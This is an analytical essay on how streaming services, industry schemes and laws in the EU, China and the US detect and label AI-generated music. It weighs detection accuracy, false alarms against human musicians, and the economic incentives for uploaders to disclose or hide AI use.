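Detection relies on a faint, regular pattern that typical music generators leave in the sound. The model first produces a compact code for the song. A second program, the decoder, then expands that code in stages into the tens of thousands of numbers per second that make up a digital recording. The decoder repeats the same operation at regular intervals, which creates the pattern.

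Suppose the decoder's last stage turns 6,000 numbers per second into 48,000. It makes eight numbers out of each one, so any unevenness in the operation repeats 6,000 times a second and leaves tiny peaks in the recording's frequency spectrum at 6,000, 12,000 and 18,000 hertz. Listeners don't notice the peaks under the music, but software can find them by averaging the spectrum over the whole song and subtracting the smooth background. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), by Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer, describes this and shows that the position of the peaks depends on the decoder's design and hardly at all on the song or the training data.

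The method works very well on generators the researchers have studied, which Deezer says include Suno, Udio and Riffusion. But a new decoder produces peaks in different places. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says in Value the Markets' *Music streaming service Deezer adds AI song tags in fight against fraud* that the patterns change constantly, so his team keeps generating songs and updates the tool every day. Wendel reports progress on detecting generators for which Deezer has no examples, but gives no success rate.

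People can also disturb the pattern on purpose. Speeding a song up by 3% moves a peak from 6,000 to 6,180 hertz, and heavily compressing a file removes most of the highest frequencies. Soon after the tags appeared, Michigan Public (2025) reported that Deezer's researchers acknowledged users could get round the tool. *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers* (Houghton, 2026) reports that by December 2026 this was routine enough that Deezer blamed missed songs on uploaders who use special software to remove the traces.

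A tool of this kind detects generated sound, not who wrote the song. It will flag a song that a person wrote and Suno performed, but not a band's recording of a tune that Suno wrote, because that recording contains no decoder pattern. An AI vocal over real instruments leaves a weaker trace than a wholly generated track, so the tool's designers have to choose how strong a trace is enough for a tag.

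### What one false alarm in a thousand would mean

techyes' *Deezer ai music detection commercially available* reports an accuracy of 99.8% for Deezer's tool, and RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026) reports that Deezer filters out 99.9% of AI-generated music. Neither figure gives the false-alarm rate, the share of human songs wrongly flagged as AI, which a human musician needs to know. RTL's figure is a detection rate, the share of AI songs that the tool catches, and a tool could catch 99.9% of them and still flag one human song in ten.

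Around 95,000 human-made tracks reach Deezer each day. If Deezer's detection tool wrongly flagged one in 1,000, it would mislabel about 95 a day, or nearly 35,000 a year. If its 99.8% accuracy applied equally to human and AI songs, it would mislabel about 190 a day. The mistakes probably wouldn't fall evenly, since musicians who use AI software to clean up old recordings or separate a voice from its backing pass the sound through a decoder similar to those in AI song generators, and so might run a higher risk.

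Besides giving the song an embarrassing tag, Deezer would stop recommending it and could delete it if it then went six months without a stream. Unknown musicians would run the greatest risk because they have the fewest other ways to find listeners.

A tag's reliability depends on how common AI songs are among the tracks checked, and they are very common among new uploads. With 75,000 AI tracks a day, a 99.9% detection rate and one false alarm per 1,000 human-made tracks, the tool would flag about 75,020 tracks a day. About 95 of those flags would be wrong, or roughly one in 790.

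A person's playlist is different, because nearly everything in it is human-made. Suppose one saved song in 350 is AI-generated and the tool wrongly flags one human-made song in 1,000. In a playlist of 350 songs, the tool would find the AI song and wrongly flag 0.35 others on average, so about a quarter of its flags would be wrong. These errors affect Deezer's claim that 57% of newcomers have an AI song in their playlists. At the same error rate, a playlist of 300 human-made songs would have a 26% chance of containing at least one wrongly flagged track. If every newcomer had 300 songs, the true share with an AI song would be about 42%. With one false alarm in 10,000, the correction would be only about a percentage point. Deezer's 57% is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate for older music, which may well differ from the rate for new uploads.

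### Apple's tags

Apple leaves it to record labels and distributors to say whether a song is AI-generated. On 4 March 2026 it told them they could attach Transparency Tags to the artwork, track, composition and music video. The tags were optional at first, and Apple let suppliers judge what counted as AI-generated. Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags* reports that Apple planned from the start to make the tags compulsory for new deliveries.

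Separate tags for track and composition help distinguish AI covers of existing songs from songs that AI also composed. The music on Josh Fawaz's "Like a Prayer" is Madonna's, so a truthful supplier would tag only the track. If Suno generated both the composition and the recording of an instrumental, both tags would apply. Listeners couldn't see the tags at first because they were only in the release's metadata.

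In August Apple wrote to its suppliers again. They must now tag anything in which AI created a material portion of the content, and the app will show a "Made With AI" label later in the year, according to Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026). Apple's explanation of the rule includes tracks "primarily derived from a generative AI service", which Complete Music Update calls very much open to interpretation. If the app shows the same label for generated cover art and a generated song, listeners won't benefit from the four separate tags.

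Apple relies on suppliers to disclose AI use, although it has its own detection system and could check what they report. MacRumors' *Apple Music to Label AI-Generated Songs* (2026) recounts an April interview in which Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said that more than a third of monthly uploads were entirely AI-generated, but that these songs made up less than 0.5% of listening. When the disclosure tags came out, Engadget reported in *Apple Music can now flag AI content* that there was no apparent way to enforce them. If a client doesn't tell its distributor that a song is AI-generated, the distributor can leave the tag off, and Apple will treat the song as human-made.

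### Spotify's credits and badges

Spotify treats how a song was made and who the artist is as separate questions. Its AI Credits, introduced in April 2026, cover how the song was made. The song's credits list whichever parts the artist reports making with AI, such as the vocals and drums on the album version of "Like a Prayer".

The credits rely on an industry format from DDEX, a standards body. Labels and distributors use its data formats to send releases to streaming services. In 2025 Spotify backed a DDEX standard for reporting AI use separately for vocals, instruments and post-production, such as mixing. Because the format is shared, an artist needs to report AI use only once for all the services that use the format. Each service still decides whether and where to show this information.

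Spotify receives tens of thousands of credits disclosing AI use each day, and takes this as evidence that artists want to be open. The number is of little help in estimating how many artists don't disclose. Deezer alone detects around 90,000 fully generated tracks a day, and Spotify's figure also includes credits for small uses of AI and may count several for one song.

The AI Persona badge, which Spotify announced on 11 August, covers the artist's identity. Artists can apply the badge to themselves, but Spotify also reviews profiles above a certain audience size and applies it where the name and pictures appear to present a photorealistic AI-generated person. Listeners can tap the badge to see whether the artist or Spotify's reviewers applied it. Spotify notifies the artists it has badged, and they can appeal.

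The badge has a much larger effect than a credit. Spotify leaves badged artists out of its editorial playlists and, by default, its personal recommendations, except for people who choose to follow AI personas. The Velvet Sundown reached many of its listeners through Discover Weekly. In June 2025, a badge would have kept the band out of those recommendations by default if Spotify had reviewed it before it became popular. A new act with a small audience may not have met the threshold for a review.

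The word "photorealistic" limits the badge, so it wouldn't cover a cartoon band or a faceless project with abstract artwork, even if they released only Suno tracks. But human musicians behind an invented face could lose their recommendations.

The Verified by Spotify badge marks real artists rather than AI-generated songs. *Spotify Launches Verified by Spotify Badge to Help Listeners Identify Real Artists*, published by That Eric Alper, lists the criteria: steady listener activity over time, good standing under Spotify's policies, and signs of a real artist such as concert dates, merchandise and linked social accounts. At launch, profiles that mainly represented AI artists were ineligible. Spotify says that verified artists make up more than 99% of those its listeners actively search for. The figure is little guide to background listening, though, because people don't search for most of the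 music they hear through mood playlists. The badge also verifies only the artist, so someone who performs many concerts could qualify and then release an album generated with Suno.

An artist without a tick may still be real, such as a teenager who uploaded a first song last week and has no concerts or steady listeners yet. "Played by Humans", a private stamp, also marks human music. It helps musicians who seek it out, but a song without it could be human-made or AI-generated.

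### What the leaked report found

The best information on how these systems work together comes from a study by one of the three major record companies, leaked to The Guardian in December 2026. According to Houghton, AI-generated releases with millions of plays, including some by the AI singers Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, were labeled on some services but not on others. Lee (2026), in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*, reports that the study found unlabeled music by these two singers on Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube.

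The companies' replies reflect how each one gets its information. Apple said it was asking the labels and distributors involved to review the tracks and add tags. Deezer, which the study rated the most consistent, said its tool would probably catch the missed songs after an update. YouTube updated the tracks the newspaper had pointed out. Spotify said it labels AI personas only where listeners might mistake them for people. But the flagged profiles that presented AI artists as human musicians still had no badge when the story appeared, almost three months after the rollout began.

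The list of unlabelled songs came from a major record company, which competes with AI music and had a reason to look for failures. It also doesn't show what share of all AI songs go unlabelled. The list is still strong evidence about the audience threshold in Spotify's plan, because these were well-known acts, the kind of profile reviewers were meant to reach first. Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told The Guardian that the services were being "very permissive" and relied too heavily on uploaders to volunteer the information.

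### Services that restrict or ban AI songs

When Complete Music Update compared the services in August, Tidal was labelling AI-generated tracks and paying them no royalties. In November it announced a ban, and Houghton reports that removals start in mid-December 2026, after Tidal found that more than 43% of uploads over three months were AI-generated. Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, has refused music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI since January 2026. Engadget reports that Bandcamp uses its own detection tools to find such music and that users can report it.

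A service that removes the songs it detects as AI-generated doesn't need to label them, and listeners can't learn anything from a song's absence. Wrongly flagging a song also does more harm, because the musician loses sales as well as recommendations.

YouTube focuses on imitated voices and payouts. On 4 December, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube would scan for AI-generated content that simulates the singing voice of any artist who signs up. The artist can then ask for its removal or leave it online. If Jorja Smith had signed up, such a scan might have found "I Run" without her fans' help. On the same day, YouTube began to exclude fully AI-generated tracks from music subscription payouts. These tracks keep their advertising income (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube says AI music was ‘pulling money away from human artists’*), and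 songs that use AI only as a production aid remain eligible for subscription payouts (Boles, 2026, *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts*).

Uploaders to YouTube must also declare realistic altered or synthetic content, and TikTok has a similar rule. TikTok itself adds labels when a file carries hidden data identifying an AI tool. Both systems developed around video. If someone films a real dance to an AI-generated song, the footage is not synthetic, and the clip may well carry no label. Many people first heard "I Run" in clips like this.

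### Where an AI-assisted song falls

Most of these rules are written for fully generated songs and are harder to apply when a person did part of the work. In July 2026, a group of music organisations, including the US and international record-industry associations (RIAA and IFPI) and the Recording Academy, tried to settle the boundary with a voluntary labelling scheme. ArtistDirect's *Global Music Industry Launches AI-Generated Music Labels* (2026) describes its two tags, which services would show in the same way as the "Explicit" mark. "AI-Generated" applies to songs made from text prompts and to songs in which a machine supplied the lead vocal or the main instrumental part. "AI-Assisted" applies when people used AI for particular elements but kept creative control.

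This definition gives the lead vocal far more weight than other systems do. "I Run" would count as AI-Generated under it because Suno supplied the voice, even if people wrote and produced the rest. Two hypothetical songs show how much the rules differ. The first, released by a real artist, has an AI lead vocal over music that people played. On the second, people perform everything and use AI only to mix it.

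| System | AI lead vocal, human backing | Human performance, AI mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer's tag | Only if the tool classes the track as fully generated | No |
| Apple's tags | Yes, if the supplier considers the vocal a material portion | Probably not |
| Spotify's AI Credits | Yes, if the artist reports it | Yes, if the artist reports it |
| Spotify's AI Persona badge | No | No |
| July 2026 industry scheme | "AI-Generated" | "AI-Assisted" |
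| YouTube's subscription payouts | Still paid | Still paid |
| ARIA's charts | Apparently excluded | Allowed |

An honest musician would therefore give different companies different but truthful answers about the same recording. For listeners, "Made With AI" on Apple Music and "AI-Generated" under the industry scheme may describe the same song, or songs made with very different amounts of AI.

### Charts and radio

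Charts don't usually label AI songs, but several now exclude them. Australia's rule of August 2026 followed a similar decision in Sweden that January, when the Swedish branch of IFPI kept "Jag vet, du är inte min", by an act called Jacub, off the national chart although it had topped Spotify's Swedish list. IFPI's Swedish rule excludes songs that are mainly AI-generated. The team behind Jacub objected that people had written the song and used AI as a tool. Fawaz offered the same defence a few months later.

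In July the major record companies asked charts around the world to do the same (Tate, 2026, *Major labels call for AI slop songs to be banned*). In Wendel's survey, 60% supported keeping fully AI-generated tracks out of major charts. To exclude songs that are mainly AI-generated, chart compilers need to know how each song was made, and they depend on the same credits, detection tools and journalists as everyone else.

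Billboard kept "I Run" off the US chart on copyright grounds. It reserves the right to withhold songs in copyright disputes that may lead to their removal from streaming services. It had no such objection to Breaking Rust or Xania Monet.

Radio stations face even fewer requirements, and these are mostly company policies. iHeartMedia, the largest radio group in the United States, adopted the slogan "Guaranteed Human" in November 2025. It promised not to use AI presenters or play music with synthetic singers who pretend to be human. The word "pretend" makes it debatable whether the promise covers Xania Monet, whose face and voice are invented, because Telisha Jones has been open about both.

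### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act splits the duty between the company that makes a generator, which the Act calls the provider, and the person who uses it. The provider must mark generated audio in a machine-readable form so that software can recognise it as artificial, and the mark must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but in May the EU's negotiators agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December. It covers Suno and its competitors if they offer their services in the EU.

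Listeners don't see or hear a machine-readable mark, so somebody has to read it and tell them. Article 50 doesn't oblige a streaming service such as Spotify to do so, because the service neither made the generator nor used it to make the song. The mark could still help Deezer or Apple a great deal in detecting AI-generated songs, because a mark that a generator inserts deliberately is easier to find than a pattern it leaves by accident.

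The person who uses the generator, whom the Act calls the deployer, has to tell the audience only in some cases. For music, the relevant case is deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A song that clones Drake's voice fits that definition. The Velvet Sundown's songs probably don't, since the band didn't resemble an existing one. If so, the songs could have appeared on a European streaming service without Article 50 requiring the deployer to tell listeners they were AI-generated.

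The Act's disclosure rule for deepfakes is lighter when they are part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work. The deployer only has to disclose that the deepfake exists, in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". For a song, a line in the description might be enough, while a spoken warning over the first verse would presumably hamper enjoyment. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, although someone who uploads songs to earn royalties would have difficulty claiming that exemption.

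An exception to the generator's duty is important for AI-assisted songs. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that don't substantially alter what the user puts in, need not mark their output. An automatic mastering program should qualify. Suno's Covers feature, which turns a hummed tune into a finished recording, should not, because it substantially alters the input.

The Act also has an exception for human review, but it applies only to text that informs the public on matters of public interest, not to music. Listening to fifty Suno takes and editing the best one therefore doesn't remove any duty a producer has to disclose a deepfake.

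The European Commission also has a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed spoken notices for audio-only deepfakes, repeated during longer recordings. Such notices would suit a fake interview better than a three-minute song.

### China

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further because they bind the generator, the user and the platform. The generator must put hidden data in the file, including a code that identifies the company that made it. If the output could mislead people, as synthetic voices can, it must also carry a notice that people can see or hear. For audio, this can be a spoken announcement, an on-screen notice or a short rhythm. The rhythm in the accompanying national standard is short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

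Anyone who uploads generated content must declare it. The platform then checks the file and puts it into one of three classes:

- If the hidden data show that the content is AI-generated, the platform tells users that it is.
- If there are no such data but the uploader declares AI use, the platform says the content may be AI-generated.
- If neither exists but the platform finds other traces of AI, it says the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

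Under this system, listeners get a warning even if the uploader doesn't disclose that a song is AI-generated, and the wording reflects how sure the platform is. If the platform wrongly flags a musician's own recording, the song would carry the word "suspected", which is milder than a plain AI tag but may put listeners off just as much.

The measures forbid people to remove or forge labels. They also let a company that runs a generator supply a file without the perceptible notice if the user asks for one, provided that the company has explained the user's duty to label the file and keeps a record for at least six months. The measures don't specify which parts of an AI-assisted song, such as the lead vocal, must be generated before the song needs a label. A song with a synthetic singer would seem to need a notice regardless of who wrote it, but it is less clear whether a song with a generated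 drum part would.

### The United States

US federal law doesn't require music services to label AI-generated songs. The closest law is California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 after a delay. It applies to companies whose image, video or audio generators have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed hidden information in each file, including the company's name and the system's version, and let users add a visible or audible notice. They must also provide a free tool that lets anyone check whether their system made a file.

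Like the European rule, this puts the information in the file and lets the user decide whether to tell listeners. From 2027 California will also require large online platforms, including social media, file-sharing, mass-messaging services and search engines, to show the hidden information to their users. The definition doesn't list streaming services such as Spotify, so TikTok will probably have to show the origin of a generated clip while a music app plays the same song unlabelled.

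The AI Labeling Act, introduced in Congress in 2023, would require a clear notice on AI-generated audio. The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced there in 2025, would let people control digital replicas of their voices and have unauthorised copies taken down. It would have helped Jorja Smith if the voice on "I Run" was a replica of hers, but it would not apply to an invented singer's voice.

### Books and news

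Book publishing also separates disclosure to a company from disclosure to the public. Since September 2023, authors who publish through Amazon's self-publishing service have had to report AI-generated text, images and translations, even if they edited the result heavily. They needn't report AI-assisted work, which Amazon defines as work that the author created and then refined with AI. Unlike Apple's planned label, the author's answer doesn't appear on the book's page. Since 2025, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has offered a "Human Authored" certification that lets writers show that a person wrote the text, with allowance for small uses of AI such as spelling checks.

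News organisations put more weight on who takes responsibility. In 2023 the Associated Press told its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material that they have to check. Similarly, the EU's exception for text means a newspaper doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote an article if a person reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Readers can then complain to the editor about a mistake. But a song contains no facts for an editor to check, and listeners say they want to know whether there was a singer.

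## What kind of disclosure serves listeners and musicians?

Few people can recognise an AI-generated song by ear, so a listener who wants to avoid such songs needs to be told which ones they are. Friedrichsen and colleagues argue for labels on this basis, writing in ProMarket that consumers can make informed choices only if artists and music services are open about AI. Critics of labels can accept that and still worry that labels harm musicians, or doubt that dishonest uploaders would use them.

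### What a label can do for people

People can care who made a song even if they can't hear the difference. A coffee drinker who pays extra for a fair-trade bag can't taste the farmer's wage, but the shop still isn't entitled to lie about it. This answers one objection to the informed-choice argument, that a listener who enjoys a song loses nothing by not knowing who made it. On that view, if people rate the same recording lower under an AI label, the label may only reinforce a prejudice.

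Leaving songs unlabelled also affects how listeners judge them. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-made and human-made art, found that without labels people tend to assume humans made the works they like, whatever the source. An AI-generated song that people like therefore gains any extra appeal that a human author would add. Wu and Holmes, quoted in Music Business Worldwide, say this deprives human creators of "credit and compensation" for the work that AI products derive from.

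The fair-competition argument for disclosure is that musicians share a royalty pool with AI-generated tracks, so they lose money when listeners play an AI song they would have skipped had they known its origin. As Lauren Joyce implied with her remark about synthetic guitars, cheap production isn't cheating in itself. A label removes only the advantage AI songs gain when listeners mistake them for human-made ones, and leaves the cost advantage in place.

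The argument for disclosure is much stronger when someone deliberately misleads listeners about who made a song. Music Business Worldwide reports that Sony Music has asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 songs in which fraudsters used AI to impersonate its artists. Murphy Campbell, a folk musician from North Carolina, found AI-cloned covers of her songs on her own Spotify profile. A stranger then claimed ownership of her genuine recordings on YouTube.

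Labels might also protect trust in human-made music. Jakesch and colleagues showed people human-written Airbnb profiles and told them that either a person or an AI had written them. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), attributing profiles to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles, a pattern the researchers call the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes Amazon as a mixed setting, where readers can suspect any book of being AI-generated.

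Some listeners now suspect musicians of passing off AI-generated songs as their own. *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* ("When 'suspected AI' becomes a sin, how can musicians prove their innocence?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the experience of Lee Neitzel, an American musician with more than 30 years in the business. He remade a song he had released in 2010 and asked 210 strangers for their opinions. About a tenth of them brought up AI, and some doubted that the song was his. Reliable labels would help Neitzel by directing suspicion at songs that are AI-generated, but patchy labels could hurt him, because they remind listeners that the catalogue includes AI songs without reliably showing which ones they are.

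### What a label costs

A truthful label can reduce what people get out of the music. Wu and Holmes's listeners imagined fewer stories when they saw an AI label, and someone who would have pictured a chase but now pictures nothing is worse off for that minute. Supporters of labels can reply that the effect is small and that most people say they want labels, although people answering those surveys aren't told about this effect. It might be better to show labels by default and let listeners turn them off.

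Musicians who use AI for part of a song have a different problem, because listeners may assume that AI made all of it. Raj and colleagues found that readers marked a story down about as much when a person had used AI as when AI had written it alone. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), Altay and Gilardi linked people's scepticism about AI-labelled news headlines to the assumption that AI had done all the work. If listeners make the same assumption, an accurate label on an AI-assisted song would mislead them.

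This is a good argument against a vague label, but a more precise label might avoid the problem. Brüns and Meißner (2024), cited in Wu, Zhang and Mehra's *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), found that people reacted less badly to brands that presented AI as an assistant than to brands that presented it as a replacement for people. That result concerns marketing, though, and the readers of those co-written stories were less forgiving.

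The most unjust harm falls on people who used no AI. In April 2026 the American metalcore band Zao was about to release an EP when TuneCore, its distributor for more than ten years, questioned whether the band had used generative AI. Zao published its recording sessions to clear itself, but at first couldn't reach a person at TuneCore who could explain the decision. TuneCore also flagged a song by the dancehall veteran Papa Michigan, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *AI false positive becoming more common in music* (2026). He responded by posting footage of the studio and the musicians who had played on the track.

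These musicians could at least point to live instruments as evidence that they made the music. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that detection tools wrongly flag electronic music most often, including tracks from the 1980s, before AI song generators existed.

Musicians would be accused of using AI even if nothing were labelled. The Reddit community r/AIMusicBlacklist collects the names of suspected AI musicians, and some electronic producers publicly investigate their colleagues. An official label with a right of appeal is better for the accused than a rumour, provided that a person reads the appeal. Zao had session recordings and a long career as evidence, but a teenager who made a track on a laptop may have little more than the finished file.

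### The incentive to hide

Suppose a song would earn V if its listeners knew nothing about the AI. An honest label costs the uploader a share d of that and leaves V(1 − d). An uploader who hides the AI still earns V unless someone exposes the song, which happens with probability q, and then the song earns only L. On average, hiding brings in (1 − q)V + qL. Honesty pays better when

q > dV / (V − L)

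Let V be 100, L be 40 and d be 0.2. The threshold is then 20/60, so honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is above one third. If the label also takes the song out of recommendations and d rises to 0.5, the threshold is 50/60, or 83%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured V, L, d or q for real songs, but changing them shows which uploaders are likely to be honest:

| Situation (V = 100 throughout) | d | L | Honesty pays if the chance of exposure is above |
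|---|---|---|---|
| A label with no other consequences | 0.2 | 40 | 33% |
| A label that also ends recommendations | 0.5 | 40 | 83% |
| Exposure comes late, after most of the plays | 0.2 | 70 | 67% |
| Exposure also costs an established artist 90 from other songs | 0.2 | −50 | 13% |
| The service removes every AI song it learns of | 1 | 0 | Never |

The third row resembles the case of "Like a Prayer", whose AI credit appeared about thirteen weeks after its release. A hit may have earned most of its money by then. The fourth row shows that a musician with a back catalogue and a reputation to protect should disclose even when detection is poor. The people who made Sienna Rose can drop that name and start again under another, so self-declaration works worst for anonymous uploaders, the group that worries listeners most.

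The last row describes a service that bans AI music. An uploader who admits to using AI there earns nothing, while one who hides it earns something until the service finds out, so the ban depends entirely on detection. If exposure attracts curious listeners, as it did for The Velvet Sundown, L can be higher than what an honest label would leave, and hiding the use of AI would then earn more even if exposure were certain.

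Wu, Zhang and Mehra work out a fuller version in which makers can also choose not to use AI. Labeled work keeps a fraction f of its value, and f varies from audience to audience. If the platform catches a maker hiding the use of AI, the work's value to viewers is multiplied by a further factor k, and the platform charges a penalty p. In the terms used above, d is 1 − f, L is fkV − p, and the condition for honesty is the same. In their example, k is 0.8 and the detector is right 60% of the time. With those values and no penalty, makers who use AI disclose it only if the label leaves at least 77% of the value.

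In the full model, makers whose audiences mind AI most do the work themselves, those whose audiences mind it somewhat use AI and hide it, and those whose audiences hardly mind it disclose that they use it. If music follows this pattern, the AI credits that Spotify receives come disproportionately from genres where listeners mind AI least, such as dance, and some singer-songwriters use AI without crediting it.

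The model is also a reason not to count on platforms to enforce disclosure. In it, a disclosure rule raises the platform's profit only when the quality of AI work and the cost savings from using AI are both moderate. Once AI work is good enough, the platform earns the most by setting the penalty for breaking the rule to zero.

Wu and colleagues find that disclosure always lowers makers' total profit, but this result doesn't fully apply to music. In their model, the revenue a labelled work loses goes to no one else. Spotify divides a pool of revenue, so if people play a labelled song less and other songs more, the money goes to other musicians. The model also assumes that people whose work a detector wrongly flags can clear their names for free, which Zao could not do.

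### When silence gives the game away

In one economic theory, disclosure doesn't have to be mandatory. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if sellers can prove how good their product is, buyers will assume the worst of any seller who keeps quiet, so nearly all sellers will disclose.

Suppose eleven songs differ only in how much of the work people did, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10, and listeners value each song by its human share. Listeners who can't tell the songs apart value every one at the average, 50. The makers of the five songs above 50 gain by proving their share, and when they do, the average of the undisclosed songs falls to 25. The makers at 30, 40 and 50 then gain by disclosing too, which leaves 0, 10 and 20, with an average of 10. The maker at 20 discloses next, and then the maker at 10. Only the fully generated song remains undisclosed, so listeners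 can infer that people did none of the work on it.

The argument only works if makers can easily prove what they claim, and some musicians, like the teenager with the laptop, can't. Listeners must also notice when a maker discloses nothing and hold it against them. Most people have probably never opened a song's credits, so they wouldn't notice a missing AI credit.

That second failure keeps the process from starting. Listeners who assume every unlabelled song is human work value all eleven songs at 100, not 50. The human musician then gains nothing by proving a song is human work, and the AI user would only lose by disclosing AI use. Listeners would have to become suspicious before they could infer AI use from silence, and they would then also suspect musicians like Neitzel.

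### What people conclude from a missing label

Partial labelling can make this worse if listeners start to assume that unlabelled songs have been checked. When only some news items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. Researchers call this the implied truth effect, and *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that it persists when participants have read an explanation of the labelling policy. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a similar effect in an experiment on images. Labels on AI-generated pictures made people less likely to believe the false claims beside them, but more likely to believe false claims beside human-made pictures.

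The effect isn't certain. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study of news labels by Sietsema and others in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. All these experiments concern claims that can be true or false, so a missing label on a song may affect listeners differently.

Whether a listener can safely assume that an unlabelled song is human-made depends on where they found it. Suppose that labels catch half of all AI-generated songs and never flag a human one. In playlists where one saved song in 350 is AI-generated, only about one unlabelled song in 700 is, so that assumption is sensible. Among new uploads, half of which may be AI-generated, one unlabelled song in three would be AI-generated.

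*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) discusses the same problem with the hidden data that some AI tools attach to files. Users can easily remove this data, and they will have reason to do so unless platforms treat files without it as suspect. Treating files this way is fair only if genuine recordings carry such data too.

A streaming service could partly achieve this by making suppliers answer a question about AI for every new song and showing the answer, including "no AI used" and "not stated". Listeners could then tell whether a supplier had denied using AI or had not said. An uploader who hid the AI would have to lie. A distributor can punish a lie under its contract more easily than an omission, and a heavier punishment lowers L.

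The streaming companies seem open to the first half of this. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Music industry launches AI-generated content labels* (2026), their American trade group, the Digital Media Association, responded to the record industry's scheme by asking music suppliers for more detailed and accurate information, which also leaves the work to the suppliers.

### How much a label should explain

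The law firm Venable (2026) argues that labelling music only as "AI" or "not AI" is too crude, because AI may have supplied anything from the lyrics to the vocals, mixing or artwork. The industry scheme of July 2026 has two grades. Smithsonian Magazine describes one design that marks AI-generated songs with a capital "AI" and AI-assisted ones with a lower-case "ai". Listeners could easily miss the difference on a phone screen, and a voice assistant would pronounce both the same way.

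The scheme also covers less than its label names suggest. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) states that for now it leaves out lyrics, composition, videos and cover art. A band could therefore record a song composed by Suno, with lyrics from a chatbot, and need no label. Xania Monet's songs would carry the stronger label because the lead vocal is synthetic, although Telisha Jones writes the lyrics. A listener who relied on the labels to tell whether a person wrote the lyrics would be wrong in both cases.

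Music supervisor Frederic Schindler has proposed more detailed disclosure through a "Music Facts" panel, modelled on American food labels, with "AI Generated" as one of four origin categories. But *Unspectacular Feed* found that readers who saw detailed disclosures about AI in news checked sources more and reported less trust and less interest in subscribing, even though they said they preferred the detail.

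The best compromise seems to be a short phrase naming what the AI did, with a full list of AI uses in the credits. "AI vocals" is shorter than "AI-assisted" and much more informative. By Haven's and Fawaz's own accounts, it fits "I Run" and most of what was contentious about "Like a Prayer". It would also let listeners who mind a synthetic singer but not a synthetic drum part act on that preference.

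### The song, the artist and the place on the screen

Spotify labels artist profiles partly because they are easier to classify than artists' use of AI. The company says in Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) that artists use AI across a broad spectrum, but that it can help make "a clear determination" of whether a profile represents an actual human. A profile badge suits listeners who become attached to a performer, such as Horder's mother-in-law, who wanted concert tickets.

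A badge confirming that an artist is real doesn't show whether the artist's songs were generated, and it would not have helped Murphy Campbell. The fake songs were on her own page, where a badge would have made them more convincing. Song labels could have exposed them if the uploader had been honest or a detection tool had caught them. A service that wants to prevent listeners from mistaking both who the artist is and how a song was made needs artist badges and song labels.

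Most people who see a credit two taps away already suspect that AI was used. A label beside the title reaches everyone, but it may put some people off before they press play. Placement also affects whether uploaders declare AI use. A more visible label probably raises d, so the chance of exposure would have to be higher before declaring became the better choice for uploaders. If Spotify moved its AI credits onto the main playing screen and did nothing to find undeclared songs, fewer uploaders would declare.

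Recommendations are a sensible place to begin disclosure. Listeners have had no chance to look into a song the service picks for them, and most streaming users in Wendel's 2025 survey wanted to know if such songs are AI-generated.

### Labelling AI or certifying people

Certifying songs as human-made avoids a problem with AI labels, which can lead listeners to wrongly assume that any unlabeled song was made by a human. If a badge marks songs confirmed as human-made, a song without it is just unconfirmed, which is true of most music.

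It is less clear whether the badge would benefit musicians. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, a soundtrack credit raised ratings, which looks like a reward for human work. But Sikhondze, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Willing to Pay for Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Products?*, tested three kinds of product and found that telling people a human had made the item had no effect for functional products or for highly creative ones, such as wall art. The badge could still help people who deliberately look for human music, even if it doesn't change how anyone else hears a song.

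Certification also puts the burden of proof on musicians who haven't changed how they work, and beginners have the least evidence to offer. That evidence is also getting easier to fake. Zao's session recordings were persuasive in 2026, but Suno's Studio can already export a song's parts one by one, so a folder of separate tracks proves less than it used to. Filmed sessions and live performances are still harder to fake. Voluntary certification is useful to musicians who can produce such evidence, but making it compulsory would shut out many who can't.

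### Declaration and detection need each other

Self-declaration can cover things that software can't detect from the audio, such as who wrote the lyrics. But in the model it works only if hiding AI use is risky, and detection creates that risk. Without detection, q depends on journalists, rival producers and Reddit users, who mostly look at songs that are already famous.

The more people can use a detector, the easier it becomes to learn how to evade it. Susser and colleagues call this the "detection dilemma", a term from earlier work by Leibowicz and others. Deezer's free tool lets anyone check a playlist, so an uploader could release a disguised track and see whether the tool detects it.

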